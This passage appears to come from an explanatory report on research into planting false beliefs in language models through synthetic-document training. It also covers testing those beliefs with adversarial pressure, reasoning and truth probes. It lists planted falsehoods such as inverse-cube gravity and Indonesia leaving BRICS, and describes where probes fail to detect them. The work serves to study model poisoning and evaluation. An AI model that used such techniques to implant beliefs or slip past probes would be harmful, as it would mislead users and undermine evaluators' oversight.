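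The researchers then challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false, asking them to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions often gave it up. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the most obviously false claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

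More reasoning didn't help much either. In a separate experiment with six claims, Qwen3-32B wrote up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering, and the planted beliefs did not consistently decline. In one case, it noted that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes but still chose 450°F. Its reasoning showed a false belief about 350°F, but only someone who knew the right temperature would have recognized the mistake.

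Slocum and colleagues also trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the planted claims. They counted a claim as successfully planted only when the probe labeled it true and the real fact false. Claims planted through instructions and through document training both met this standard at a high rate, except for the most obviously false ones. The probes could therefore often detect which version a model currently represented as true. But they gave similar readings for models that abandoned the claim under pressure, so a reading may reflect the current instructions instead of a lasting belief.

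A stricter test looked for any consistent internal difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, using labels based on the actual truth, and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for each topic. For claims planted by document training, the results depended on plausibility:

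| Type of false claim | Example | Did the probe detect the falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Generally yes |
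| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Generally yes |

Slocum and colleagues interpret a detected falsehood as a sign that the model may still "know" the claim is false, and an undetected one as a sign that it genuinely believes the claim. The first inference is weaker. They found that the probe also responded to signs of hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have detected the style of the training documents.

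The undetected claims are the hardest false beliefs to find. The probe did not linearly separate them from genuine knowledge, even though its training labels were correct. An evaluator could tell from the model's internal states that it represents Indonesia's withdrawal as true, but would have to check the news to learn that the withdrawal never happened.

Planted beliefs may also be easier to find than natural ones. They usually began to appear after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a single claim, whereas a system may form a false belief about a rejected option from very little experience. Planting a belief can also change other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to track these changes in two language models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs changed as expected, but so did unrelated ones. The 8-billion-parameter model kept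 its unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always update the related ones.

The planted claims weren't inert in these experiments, because the researchers chose questions and tasks in which the claims would affect the answer. When a false belief about a rejected option arises naturally, an evaluator doesn't know in advance which question to ask or which statement to give the probe.
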